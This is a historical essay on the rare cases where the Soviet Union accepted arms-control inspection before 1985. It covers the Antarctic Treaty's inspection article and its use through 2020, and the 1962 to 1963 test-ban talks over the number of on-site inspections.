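# When Moscow accepted inspection before Gorbachev: from the Antarctic Treaty to peaceful nuclear explosions

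## On-site inspection and Moscow's general refusal, 1946 to 1958

The Soviet Union generally refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory to check whether it was keeping its arms control agreements. The refusal began in 1946, when the United States proposed the first plan for international control of atomic energy, and lasted until Mikhail Gorbachev's government reversed it after 1985. In those four decades Moscow nevertheless signed several agreements that provided for inspection, covering Antarctica, the Moon, the seabed, civil nuclear plants in other countries and, in a 1976 treaty, nuclear explosions for engineering purposes on Soviet territory.

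American officials often claimed that the Soviets had never been willing even to discuss on-site inspection. *The politics of verification*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the mid-1980s, contradicts them. It reports that 6 of the 9 Soviet proposals in a compilation of arms control offers included some intrusive form of monitoring, compared with 20 of the 22 American ones. The count gives little indication of how many proposals were serious, and a few of the Soviet ones were attached to calls for general and complete disarmament, which had no chance of agreement. Still, Soviet diplomats had a worked-out position on when inspectors could come, and it explains the refusals better than a love of secrecy alone.

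### Inspectors and satellites

An on-site inspection is a visit by another party's people to a place or facility to check that its owner is keeping an agreement. According to the SIPRI chapter *Technology and politics*, chemical weapons negotiators distinguished inspectors who stay throughout an operation from those who come at fixed intervals, at irregular intervals, up to an agreed number of times, or as soon as something happens.

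The most important political distinction is between routine and challenge inspections. Routine inspectors visit sites the host has declared and follow a known procedure, and their arrival implies no accusation. A challenge inspection starts from one party's suspicion and may take inspectors to a site the host never declared. Governments find routine inspections much easier to accept, but a state can evade them by cheating at undeclared sites.

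National technical means are a state's remote ways of checking, such as satellites that photograph missile sites and seismometers that register distant explosions. The phrase entered treaty language in 1972, with the US-Soviet treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. That treaty and its successors forbid each side to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide things from them. According to SIPRI, none of the treaties defines the term. The Americans did not want to discuss their more sensitive systems, and an incomplete list might have left unlisted systems unprotected. American negotiators supposed that the Soviets did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries.

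A state can use its satellites without anyone's permission, but inspectors need the host's cooperation. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, wrote in *Verification* that this was the great merit of technical means, because a state can learn what it needs without intruding on another's military or commercial secrets. They also noted that many states have no satellites and that even excellent images leave room for dispute about what they show.

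No country had satellites in 1946 or 1955. Until about the time of the first satellites, "inspection" was the ordinary word for what is now called verification. A Soviet diplomat who refused inspection in those years was therefore refusing most of the checks a Western government could have relied on. Moscow at first also objected to satellite photography, calling it a breach of international law, and dropped the objection in 1963 without ever explaining why.

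Reciprocity, a word that recurs in Soviet proposals, means that each side gets the same access it gives the other. Some treaties also let a state refuse access to a party that has refused it access. The principle was awkward for Washington too. SIPRI quotes William Colby, a former head of the CIA, who doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

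### Disarmament first

Moscow had been more open to inspection in the 1920s. In 1928 the Soviet government proposed a disarmament convention based partly on reciprocity, with an international commission to monitor compliance. A second draft a few weeks later allowed on-site inspection where there was a well-founded suspicion of a breach. Kokeyev and Androsov identify this as the first official Soviet proposal to include the idea. They note that American instructions of the same decade ruled out inspection by any foreign body or individual.

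After 1945 the two governments reversed their positions. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for an international authority over all atomic energy, under which the United States would give up its control in stages as the authority proved able to work. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, with a convention banning atomic weapons first and measures to enforce it afterward.

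Kokeyev and Androsov explain Moscow's refusal of the Baruch Plan mainly by the fear that it would preserve American superiority while American bombs stayed intact. They add that Moscow wanted to remain free to catch up in atomic research in case the United States would not accept a complete ban, a reason Soviet speakers did not advertise at the time. This second reason has little to do with spying, which suggests that the doctrine was not the whole motive for every refusal.

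The doctrine held that the extent of inspection should follow the extent of disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev put this bluntly to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on 27 July 1961, according to a Soviet record published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). He argued that if every country were monitored before disarmament began, there would for a time be monitoring without disarmament, and this would be "nothing other than intelligence". The other side would also have seen what the Soviet Union possessed, which might give it a reason to abandon disarmament altogether.

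Moscow argued that each stage of disarmament should have its own inspection, covering only what the parties had promised for that stage. Once armies and weapons were gone, there would be nothing left to spy on, and inspectors could go anywhere, including Soviet inspectors in the United States.

At the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin made the same point by complaining that the delegates were arguing over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI suggests an American might have replied that, before going to the trouble of shooting a bear, one would like to know that the skin will keep.

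The case of Open Skies suggests that the espionage argument had considerable merit. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, and Moscow refused on the ground that the pictures would help American bombers find their targets. Documents that historians have since seen support this worry. By SIPRI's account, the United States already had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces in 1955, but its Strategic Air Command lacked accurate information about where to aim them. Eisenhower's government also had a real fear of surprise attack, which the flights would have eased. The same photographs could have served both purposes, and this overlap is hard to avoid. SIPRI's *Introduction* to the book observes that hardly any device that monitors a treaty can avoid picking up other information.

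The doctrine had a weak point, however, which became clear in 1961 when the two governments agreed on a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. The text promised inspectors unrestricted access, without veto, to all places as necessary for effective verification. McCloy then wrote to the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, that inspectors must confirm both the reductions and that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed level. Zorin replied that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". The notes to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* date both letters to 20 September, the same day as the agreed text.

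Suppose a state announces that it will scrap 100 missiles, and inspectors watch all 100 being destroyed. If they are not allowed to inspect the rest, they cannot tell whether the state has 50 missiles left or 500. In the American view, such an inspection would establish almost nothing, while in the Soviet view, counting the remaining missiles would give a hostile power a list of targets. Inspecting only the destroyed weapons works if each side already knows roughly how many the other started with, and in the 1950s the United States did not know this about the Soviet arsenal.

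Moscow softened its refusal once in this period. In March 1955 the Western powers proposed that no stage of disarmament should begin until an international control body reported that it could enforce it. On 10 May the Soviet Union partly met this demand by offering reciprocal control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament, to guard against secret preparations for a surprise attack. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said the next day that the Soviet Union had "reversed its line". A week later Washington suspended the talks against Soviet wishes, and it afterwards withdrew its own earlier positions. Eisenhower gave his Open Skies speech in July.

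SIPRI treats the episode as a missed opportunity, and it may have been one, but the offer was narrower than it sounds. The posts would have monitored the movement of troops and equipment as part of a disarmament programme that nobody had yet agreed to. Six years later, Khrushchev listed nearly the same places to McCloy and added that inspectors would not be allowed near Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases abroad.

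Kokeyev and Androsov treat the reasoning as sound only for a time. They say Western insistence on inspection bred a distrust that hardened into a fixed bias, and that this bias survived after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear strength and had much less to fear from inspection. They were defending a new policy, so they had good reason to find fault with the old one. But their point fits the record of the 1950s, when the military argument was strong because the Soviet Union was weaker.

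### What counts as an exception

Between 1946 and 1958, governments made many inspection offers that they expected the other side to reject, so a Soviet statement in favour of inspection is not enough to count as an exception to Moscow's general refusal.

1. Was the commitment binding? The control posts of 1955 fail at this point, since they never got beyond a proposal. A treaty that one side has signed and not ratified lies somewhere in between.
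2. Did it expose Soviet people or facilities? Moscow could support inspection of other countries' reactors without opening anything of its own.
3. Did it reach Soviet soil? A Soviet research station in Antarctica is a Soviet facility, with Soviet staff inside, but a foreigner who walks into it has not entered the Soviet Union.

A case counts as an exception if Moscow made a binding commitment to inspection. The other two answers show how far the case departed from the general refusal. Allowing inspectors to visit Soviet soil was the largest departure, because Soviet doctrine had put off such visits until the last stage of disarmament.

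The military liaison missions in occupied Germany show why inspection has to be defined before the questions are asked. In 1946 and 1947 the Soviet command agreed to exchange these missions with the Western occupying powers. It made the Huebner-Malinin Agreement, named after its signatories, with the Americans in 1947. Clarke, the American army commander in Europe, recalled in a covering report, *Brief of Report of Meetings Between the Commanders in Chief*, that the agreement provided for missions accredited to the staffs of the two commanders in their zones of occupation.

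The agreement was binding and reciprocal, and it put American officers inside a zone full of Soviet troops while Gromyko was arguing against inspectors at the United Nations. It therefore meets the tests of commitment and exposure, and fails only the test of soil, since the zone was German territory. But the officers were there for liaison between armies jointly occupying a defeated country. They were not arms control inspectors, because no agreement limited the forces in the zone. What they happened to see of Soviet forces was useful to Western intelligence, and by Khrushchev's definition it was only intelligence gathering. The missions do show that Moscow could accept foreign officers near its troops when both sides had them, even though its diplomats described such a presence as intolerable.

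The table below lists six later cases. In 1990 Kokeyev and Androsov dismissed some of them as principles unlikely to be used soon. The test-ban offer never became binding, but it belongs with the others because it concerned Soviet territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons.

| Year | Place | Who could inspect | On Soviet soil? |
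|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Antarctica, including Soviet stations | Observers appointed by the treaty's voting members | No |
| 1962–63 | Sites of suspected underground nuclear tests (offer only) | Foreign inspectors, two or three times a year | Yes, if the talks had succeeded |
| 1967 | The Moon and other celestial bodies | Representatives of other treaty states, on a basis of reciprocity | No |
| 1968 | Civil nuclear plants in states without nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors | No |
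| 1971 | The seabed | Any treaty state, by observation | No |
| 1976 | Sites of peaceful nuclear explosions | American observers | Yes |

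## The Antarctic Treaty: open access agreed in 1959 and used since

The earliest case in the table grew out of the International Geophysical Year (July 1957 to December 1958), when scientists from about 67 countries coordinated their observations of the Earth, the atmosphere and the Sun. Twelve governments, including the Soviet Union's, took part in the Antarctic work. Seven of them claimed territory on the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. Reynolds (1963) wrote in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a State Department briefing, that Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party in the 1952–53 season.

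The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims, and each reserved the right to make one of its own. In 1948 Washington tried to settle the question with the seven claimants but without Moscow. The Soviet Union formally protested in 1950, according to the CIA's *Summary of Soviet Activities in Antarctica* (1963). By 1958 Soviet expeditions had built stations in the sector Australia claimed, so nobody could leave Moscow out of a settlement.

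*Cold Calculations*, a history of how the treaty came to ban nuclear explosions, describes the dispute in Washington over how to respond to the Soviet Union in Antarctica. The Joint Chiefs of Staff regarded any Soviet gain there as an American loss and wanted the United States to claim all the territory it had grounds to claim. Paul Daniels, the State Department's special adviser on Antarctica, thought new American claims would alienate allies and not stop the Soviets. He wanted to include the Soviet Union in international stewardship of a demilitarised Antarctica, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sided with him.

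### How inspection entered the draft

On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven governments to a conference. The invitation, which Reynolds read out in full, proposed freedom of research for all countries, the use of Antarctica only for peaceful purposes, and a freeze on territorial claims while the treaty lasted. It did not mention inspection, and the closest it came was a sentence about "joint administrative arrangements" that the parties might find necessary.

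Diplomats from the twelve countries then met sixty times in Washington to prepare the conference. On 11 November 1958, at the twenty-sixth meeting, the American delegation submitted draft articles, one of which provided for observers to make sure that everyone kept to peaceful uses. An observer, in this and later treaties, is a person whom one party sends to visit, watch or take measurements at another party's site. The following spring, the diplomats had still not decided whether to limit the number of observers.

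On 28 April 1959 Yuri Filippov, first secretary at the Soviet embassy, called on Daniels at the State Department, and they agreed that dropping any such limit might suit both governments. On 11 May Ambassador Mikhail Menshikov had Daniels to lunch at the embassy to discuss the remaining differences. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (Daniels, 1959) covers inspection in three sentences. Menshikov brought up the article on observers, Daniels mentioned what he had agreed with Filippov, and Menshikov replied that he foresaw no major difficulty with it for the time being.

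Earlier in the same lunch, Daniels had suggested wording the treaty so that military personnel could carry out inspections, and Menshikov showed no sign of disagreeing. This is weak evidence by itself, since Daniels wanted a treaty and may have mistaken silence for consent. But the signed treaty supports his impression. Article I lets the parties use military personnel for research "or for any other peaceful purpose", and the inspection article does not exclude officers. The Soviet government had agreed that American officers could inspect its Antarctic stations while its diplomats at the test-ban talks in Geneva were resisting foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.

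After two more conversations that week, Daniels concluded that Washington and Moscow still disagreed only about which countries could join the treaty later and how to settle disputes under it.

### What each side feared

American officials worried more about what the Soviets might later do in Antarctica than about what they were already doing there. The CIA's *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* (1958), a draft dated six days after the American articles, noted that Moscow had announced one or possibly two stations in 1955 and was now planning eight or nine. Nesmeyanov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had reportedly told an American that the Soviet Union was considering launching satellites from the continent. The draft also raised the possibility of submarines, and of whaling factory ships that might one day carry satellites or even missiles.

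The drafters thought some of this far-fetched. They saw no technical advantage in launching satellites from Antarctica and expected none soon. Their worries about prestige and mapping were better founded. Soviet expeditions were charting the coast with about 400 people and a few ships, while the United States had done almost no systematic mapping there for three seasons. The drafters recommended more American stations in the interior, partly to support aircraft that would watch the Soviet stations and deliver Western scientists to them as observers. Half a year before Menshikov's lunch, therefore, some American officials were already thinking about how to get observers to Soviet bases.

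In *Fifty years on*, Beck quotes an October 1959 *New York Times* article warning that the Russians could turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania" and blackmail the southern hemisphere with missiles. Beck points out that the missiles and submarines of the day lacked the range and reliability for this. Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, feared instead that atomic power might one day make Antarctica comfortable enough to attract Soviet settlers.

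In February 1955 a Soviet newspaper spread the idea that the United States meant to test nuclear weapons in Antarctica, and within weeks many people in Chile believed it. According to the CIA, once the Soviet Union joined the Geophysical Year, its propaganda shifted from American military plans in Antarctica to praise of Soviet achievements. British diplomats at the 1959 conference thought Moscow still feared that the Americans would test a weapon there and pass it off as a scientific explosion.

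Beck concludes that Antarctica's military value was negative. Neither bloc particularly wanted bases there, but each wanted to be sure that the other would have none. A ban with free inspection suited that aim, and Moscow gave up little by accepting it. The CIA's 1963 summary contrasts Soviet work in the Arctic, done under severe security restrictions, with Soviet work in Antarctica, done openly. Inspectors would mostly see what visiting scientists already saw.

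Antarctica also fitted the Soviet doctrine that inspection should not come before disarmament. The continent had no armies or weapons to remove, so inspections could begin at once.

### The disputes that nearly stopped the treaty

The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959 and lasted six weeks. The hardest arguments were about other articles, but some of them affected who could inspect and where.

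At the May lunch Menshikov had asked why other interested countries should not be able to join the treaty. Daniels replied that the matter was complicated. He had in mind the Communist governments that Washington did not recognise, though neither man mentioned them. According to *Cold Calculations*, he held that the People's Republic of China should under no circumstances be allowed in. As a compromise, the final text opened membership to any member of the United Nations, which then excluded Beijing, and to other states only if all the voting parties agreed.

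A newcomer could take part in the treaty's meetings, with a vote and the right to inspect, only while it carried out substantial research in Antarctica. The Soviets had given Poland a small coastal station in 1959, and in its 1958 draft the CIA had expected this to bring the Soviet bloc another voice. Polish staff occupied the station for a week and did not return. Poland joined the treaty in June 1961, but it had done so little research that it could hardly claim a vote or the right to inspect.

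The territorial claims caused trouble up to the opening day. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation and chaired the conference, reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (1959) that the French wanted to drop a clause under which signing the treaty would not commit a state to recognising anyone else's claim. He refused, and the clause stayed in Article IV. Inspection depended on it more than its wording suggests, because Mirny, the main Soviet base, stood in the sector that Australia claimed. If the treaty had accepted that claim, observers might have needed Australian permission to go there.

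A dispute over nuclear explosions nearly wrecked the conference. On 19 October Argentina surprised the other delegations by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Everyone already agreed that weapon tests would be illegal, but the Americans wanted to keep the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, for science or engineering. The Soviets at first sided with the Americans, saying that the question went beyond the conference's competence, and Argentina withdrew its proposal the next day.

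The southern countries kept pressing the issue because winds from Antarctica would carry any fallout to them. On 28 October Argentina and Australia suggested allowing peaceful nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. Eleven delegations found this acceptable, but the Soviet delegation argued that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test, so the treaty should either ban all nuclear explosions or leave the subject out. Grigory Tunkin, one of the Soviet negotiators, said he could not understand how countries so worried about explosions could propose a procedure for authorising them.

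The Soviet position then changed twice in a week. On 11 November the delegation said it could accept explosions if every party with a vote consented, which amounted to a Soviet veto. American policy since 1946 had been to stay out of disarmament agreements with such a veto. Phleger was visibly angry, but the State Department then gave him permission to accept. On 17 November the Soviets proposed instead to tie the ban to any later international agreements on nuclear energy, an idea they had dismissed when Australia raised it. On 24 November Phleger accepted the ban in order to get a treaty. By then his colleagues had noticed that the American Atomic Energy Commission had never shown particular interest in setting off explosions in Antarctica. The Soviets had argued that a peaceful explosion looks just like a weapon test, and seventeen years later this became the reason for letting American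 observers onto Soviet soil.

Beck thinks the timing was lucky. The treaty was signed on 1 December 1959, after Khrushchev's visit to the United States that September and before May 1960, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations collapsed. This explains the signature better than the ratification. According to the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), Moscow deposited its ratification on 2 November 1960, half a year after the U-2 affair and more than seven months before Argentina, Australia and Chile completed theirs. The Soviet government confirmed its promise of open access in Antarctica when its anger about American spying was at its height.

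### Article VII, clause by clause

The inspection provisions are in the five paragraphs of Article VII. The first gives the right to inspect to each state that may take part in the treaty's meetings. These states, now called consultative parties, are the twelve original signatories, which hold this status permanently, and the later members that do enough research. Each appoints its own nationals as observers and sends their names to the other consultative parties. The host cannot reject a name. The paragraph sets no limit on the number of observers, as Daniels and Filippov had discussed in April, and the article sets no limit on the number of visits.

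The treaty also creates no international inspectorate, so a government can send its own team without asking a committee. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2024 by a former State Department inspector, attributes this to American insistence. The United States had found multinational inspection hard to run during the Korean War and did not want to repeat the experience.

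The second paragraph of Article VII gives each observer complete freedom of access, at any time, to any or all areas of Antarctica. Observers do not have to give notice or reasons. The same right covers routine and challenge inspections, so a government that suspects a hidden installation can send observers there without saying so.

The third paragraph allows inspection of all stations, installations and equipment, and of ships and aircraft at the points where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica. Ships at sea are not covered, and a separate article preserves every state's rights on the high seas. The whaling fleets that had worried the CIA's drafters therefore could not be inspected under this rule unless they loaded or unloaded in Antarctica.

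The fourth paragraph allows any state with the right to appoint observers to carry out aerial observation at any time over any part of the continent. Moscow had refused Open Skies over its own territory four years earlier, but Antarctica had no military targets.

The fifth paragraph requires each party to tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it means to bring. Observers need this information to know where to go and what to expect there.

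Other articles strengthen the right to inspect. Under Article VIII, observers on duty answer only to the law of their own country, so a host cannot arrest them. Under Article IX, their reports go to all the consultative parties. Article IX also lets governments use their treaty rights from the day the treaty enters into force, whether or not the parties have agreed on procedures, so no government could delay inspection by arguing about the rules.

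The treaty is much weaker on what happens after a discovery. If observers found a missile, the governments concerned would have to consult, and they could take the case to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agreed. But access is not subject to a veto, a quota or a condition of reciprocity. The treaties on the Moon and the seabed took Antarctica as a model but offered less access.

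According to CSIS, Phleger told the Senate that the inspection rights would give practical experience in "the detailed processes of international inspection". American officials hoped this experience would help with later treaties on nuclear testing, surprise attack and general disarmament, on which Moscow had so far refused inspection.

### The American Navy and its papers

The treaty entered into force on 23 June 1961. The first government to worry about what foreign inspectors might see was the American one.

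In October 1961 the US Navy was preparing its ships for the Antarctic season. It had already limited the coding equipment on board to items that foreign observers could see without harm, or with harm that the Navy could undo. But at least one ship, the USS *Arneb*, also carried other classified papers, and the Navy asked the State Department whether inspectors could read them. The Navy suggested that inspectors do no more than confirm that these items were papers.

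*Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs* (Owen, 1961) turned this into a proposed American position. Observers could look at books, documents or other papers only as far as needed to confirm what they were, and would have no right to examine their contents. American personnel would prevent any closer examination of secret or confidential documents, and stations and ships would carry as few of them as possible. George Owen sent the text to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for its agreement and described the question as one of the first instances of "inspection law".

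Exempting documents from inspection was only a proposal, and a self-interested one, but the treaty's wording leaves room for it. Article VII opens areas, stations, installations and equipment to inspection and does not mention documents. With documents exempt, observers may see every object in a station without learning what its staff use the objects for. The exemption would have protected Soviet files as well as American ones.

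### The first visits

New Zealand carried out the first inspection, in 1963, at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. Having a friendly country go first made the practice look ordinary, as the State Department wanted it to when its own turn came. American preparations included consultations with the Soviets about inspection, according to the State Department's *Index* to its published records of the period. Reynolds gave his briefing in December 1963 to an audience that evidently included people preparing for the inspections. He told them that by dispelling suspicion under Article VII they would further understanding among the countries involved.

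Secretary of State Dean Rusk's instructions to the team had the same tone. According to CSIS, he reminded the observers that all the states active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there, and that American policy was to maintain those relations.

The observers visited stations in January 1964, in two groups. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the trip lists their members and destinations. One group went to Argentine, Chilean and British stations. John Guthrie, Jack Ruina and Victor Scheffer, with an interpreter, Michel Ivy, went to French, New Zealand and Soviet stations.

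Papers Past's *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the time, describes how the second group reached its first Soviet base. The four men flew 706 miles from McMurdo to Vostok, deep in the interior, on the first of three flights that also carried American Navy builders and parts for a 130-foot antenna, which the builders were to put up at Vostok for a joint study of cosmic rays. The Soviet staff presumably expected the plane, since it was bringing the antenna. By 18 January, according to the Christchurch Press report *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964), the party was back at McMurdo after visiting Vostok, Mirny and New Zealand's Scott Base.

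The Soviet Union had planned to run four stations year-round that season, so the Americans had seen half of them, including the main base. That May, Washington published the State Department's *Report of United States Observers on Inspection of Antarctic Stations* (1964) instead of classifying it, and CSIS regards this openness as part of the design. If the visits looked friendly and the results were public, Moscow would find it harder to argue that inspection was only a cover for espionage.

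American observers returned in the 1966–67 season and again visited Soviet stations, along with Argentine, Australian, French, Japanese, South African and British ones, according to the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Report of United States observers on inspection of Antarctic stations* (1967).

The Soviets made little use of their own right to inspect. CSIS suggests that Moscow's worldwide stance against inspection held it back, even though it had an interest in watching its rivals. If so, the reason was probably diplomatic, since Moscow would have looked inconsistent sending inspectors to McMurdo while calling inspectors spies in Geneva. Russian officials joined American teams for two inspections, in January and December 2012, during a short period of better relations.

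### How often, and by whom

CSIS takes its count from the treaty's secretariat, which listed 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020. Only 13 took place before 1985, and the United States carried out 8 of those. It carried out 9 of the 47 inspections in the following 35 years. The number of inspecting countries rose from 12 in the first three decades to 22 in the next three.

Britain has carried out only 8 inspections but has visited 138 sites, more than any other country. Australia inspected once in the treaty's first twenty years and has since become one of the most active inspectors. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*, Australia has inspected on 12 occasions since 1963. China has inspected twice, in 1990 and 2015.

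The negotiators wrote Article VII to catch military activity. A protocol on environmental protection, in force since 1998, added fuel tanks, waste and wildlife to the inspectors' work. Inspections therefore became more frequent even as fewer of them concerned weapons.

Western teams have continued to visit Russian and Chinese sites under these rules. In February 2005, observers from Britain, Peru and Australia travelled on a British naval icebreaker to 14 working stations, including Russian and Chinese ones, and boarded a Russian tourist ship, the *Professor Molchanov*, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. An American team visited Russia's Bellingshausen station and China's Great Wall station in late 2006, according to the State Department's *Report of Inspections under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* (2006). Another Australian team visited Russia's Progress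 station and China's Zhongshan station, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*.

In early 2020, two governments inspected the year-round station, now called Qinling, that China was building on Inexpressible Island in the Ross Sea. The American team's leader described its inspections for CSIS. In December 2019, Washington sent the other treaty parties the observers' names but not their destinations. About 36 hours before reaching the first station, the team told the three stations it planned to inspect that it was coming, as a courtesy and for safety. It did not tell New Zealand, which claims that coast. Staff let the observers into every part of each station. The observers found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, but they found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, as the treaty allows.

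The Australians visited Inexpressible Island that same summer. They also went to China's Taishan camp and Russia's Molodezhnaya station, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020).

### Complaints about access

Molodezhnaya illustrates the most common complaint. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*, it had been the largest Soviet station in Antarctica, and the Australian visit was the first ground inspection there since 1983, a gap of 37 years. An Australian aircraft had observed it from the air in 2010.

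In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), several governments explained what limits inspections. Aircraft and ships are expensive, and some countries have none to spare. Officials and experts lack the time, and teams need someone who speaks the station's language. Argentina and South Africa noted that inspectors visit some stations repeatedly and others hardly ever. This is partly because claimant states mostly inspect the sectors they claim. Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else.

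The replies also differed on how thorough a visit should be. The parties have agreed on checklists, which station staff can fill in beforehand. Argentina liked this because it leaves more time for looking around. Norway doubted that teams should complete too much in advance, since the most interesting information is what they find on the spot. Australia saw reasons to contact some stations first, while the United States and an environmental coalition insisted that unannounced visits must remain possible. None of the replies listed refusal of entry as an obstacle, but there is a shortage of inspectors.

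Advance notice under the fifth paragraph has worked less well than the visits. CSIS reports that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed their annual information in each of the previous ten years. China filed nothing between 2017 and 2022, though it later filed for the two most recent seasons. Almost no party reports on military personnel and equipment, although the treaty expressly requires it. Without this information, observers cannot compare what they find at a station with what the party declared.

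American inspections have also declined. The United States carried out two between 2013 and early 2024, and only one included national security officials. When CSIS published its account in 2024, the most recent inspections on record by any country dated from early 2020.

Meanwhile there is more to inspect. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish government-funded institute, says that Chinese research facilities in Antarctica play an important role in Beijing's space rivalry with the United States. The same antenna can receive data from a scientific satellite or a military one. Observers can photograph the antenna and question the staff, but the rule the US Navy wanted in 1961 would not let them read the records of what it received. Suspicion about such equipment has not ended cooperation with China. UA.News' *Australia revives Antarctic logistics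 agreement with China*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the two countries will help each other with flights, transport and emergencies in the 2026–27 season, when China also plans to start building a 4,000-metre ice runway.

Russia's activity at sea is harder to check. At the treaty parties' meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, Moscow reported that the survey ship *Akademik Aleksandr Karpinsky* had done seismic work between the Amundsen and Ross seas, off the part of the coast that no country claims. But the ship's position signals had placed it in Russian and Baltic waters throughout that season, according to *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026), published by the South African news site Daily Maverick. Daily Maverick concluded that the ship had probably faked its position while prospecting for oil and gas, which the environmental protocol bans. Moscow lists the survey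 as scientific research, which the protocol allows, and seismic data alone will not show who is right.

Article VII would have been little help in finding out. Observers would have had to know where the survey ship was, and they may board a ship only where it is loading or unloading in Antarctica. A survey ship can spend a season there without doing either.

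## The test-ban talks of 1962 and 1963: an offer of two or three inspections a year

In December 1962, three years after the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, Khrushchev offered to let foreign inspectors into the country two or three times a year in return for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The offer broke with his own doctrine, because the inspectors would have come before either side had given up any weapons. It was the closest Moscow came to allowing inspection on its own soil before 1976.

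### Why a test ban needed visitors

Scientists from both blocs had studied the problem in Geneva in the summer of 1958. Herbert Scoville of the CIA described their conclusions in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. A test in the air or under the ocean gives off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris that instruments can detect from far away. The debris from a deep underground test stays in the rock, and the test sends out only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

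Seismologists had one good way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. The scientists agreed that at least five well-placed stations had to record this first movement clearly, and small explosions are often too weak for that. With 160 to 170 control posts on land around the world, they expected to identify at least 90 per cent of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), but only a small percentage at one kiloton. Even above five kilotons, perhaps 100 events a year would remain suspicious.

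Inspectors would visit some of those places and look for recently used mine shafts, tunnels, instruments and traces of supply convoys. If suspicion was strong, they might drill hundreds of feet for radioactive rock. Scoville thought they would struggle to prove a deep explosion even in the right place. But if they visited the sites of some unexplained events at random, a government planning secret tests could never be sure of escaping detection.

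Soviet delegates in Geneva resisted anything that resembled aerial spying, but after several weeks' delay they agreed to let foreign observers fly on Soviet aircraft collecting air samples over Soviet territory. Scoville considered this their first major political concession.

### Back to three

According to Time's *Russia*, the West at first wanted 20 inspections a year and came down to 17 and then 12, while Moscow offered three. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," Khrushchev said.

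In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer of three inspections a year and proposed a new draft treaty that did not mention inspection. In April 1962 the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* recorded that Soviet negotiators still rejected any inspection inside the country. In July the departing American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, expected Khrushchev to accept one or two visits a year at most, and probably none. In a telegram the State Department later published, Thompson called Khrushchev "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles.

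In a letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) next proposed that automatic, unstaffed seismic stations, soon known as black boxes, record earth tremors on each side's territory. The idea came from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met privately. Kennedy welcomed it in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* but replied that it would take many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind.

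The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that, with the crisis over, the two governments could solve the much simpler problem of nuclear tests. He offered two or three inspections a year and three automatic stations. He believed that the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said the United States might accept two to four inspections.

In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December and released the next month, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten inspections. He said this was a large cut from the earlier American demand for 12 to 20, and that he had hoped for a similar move from Moscow, which had earlier suggested it might allow two or three. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the automatic stations, but he did not change the number of inspections. He wrote that inspection was in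 general unnecessary and that he was consenting to it only to reach agreement.

### January 1963

The two sides held ten meetings in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January. William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, met Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* describes the most productive session. Fedorenko handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations in the Soviet Union and said that some or all of them would send data to an international centre. The list revealed little that was secret, since the stations already took part in international exchanges, but it showed the Americans which instruments Moscow wanted them to rely on.

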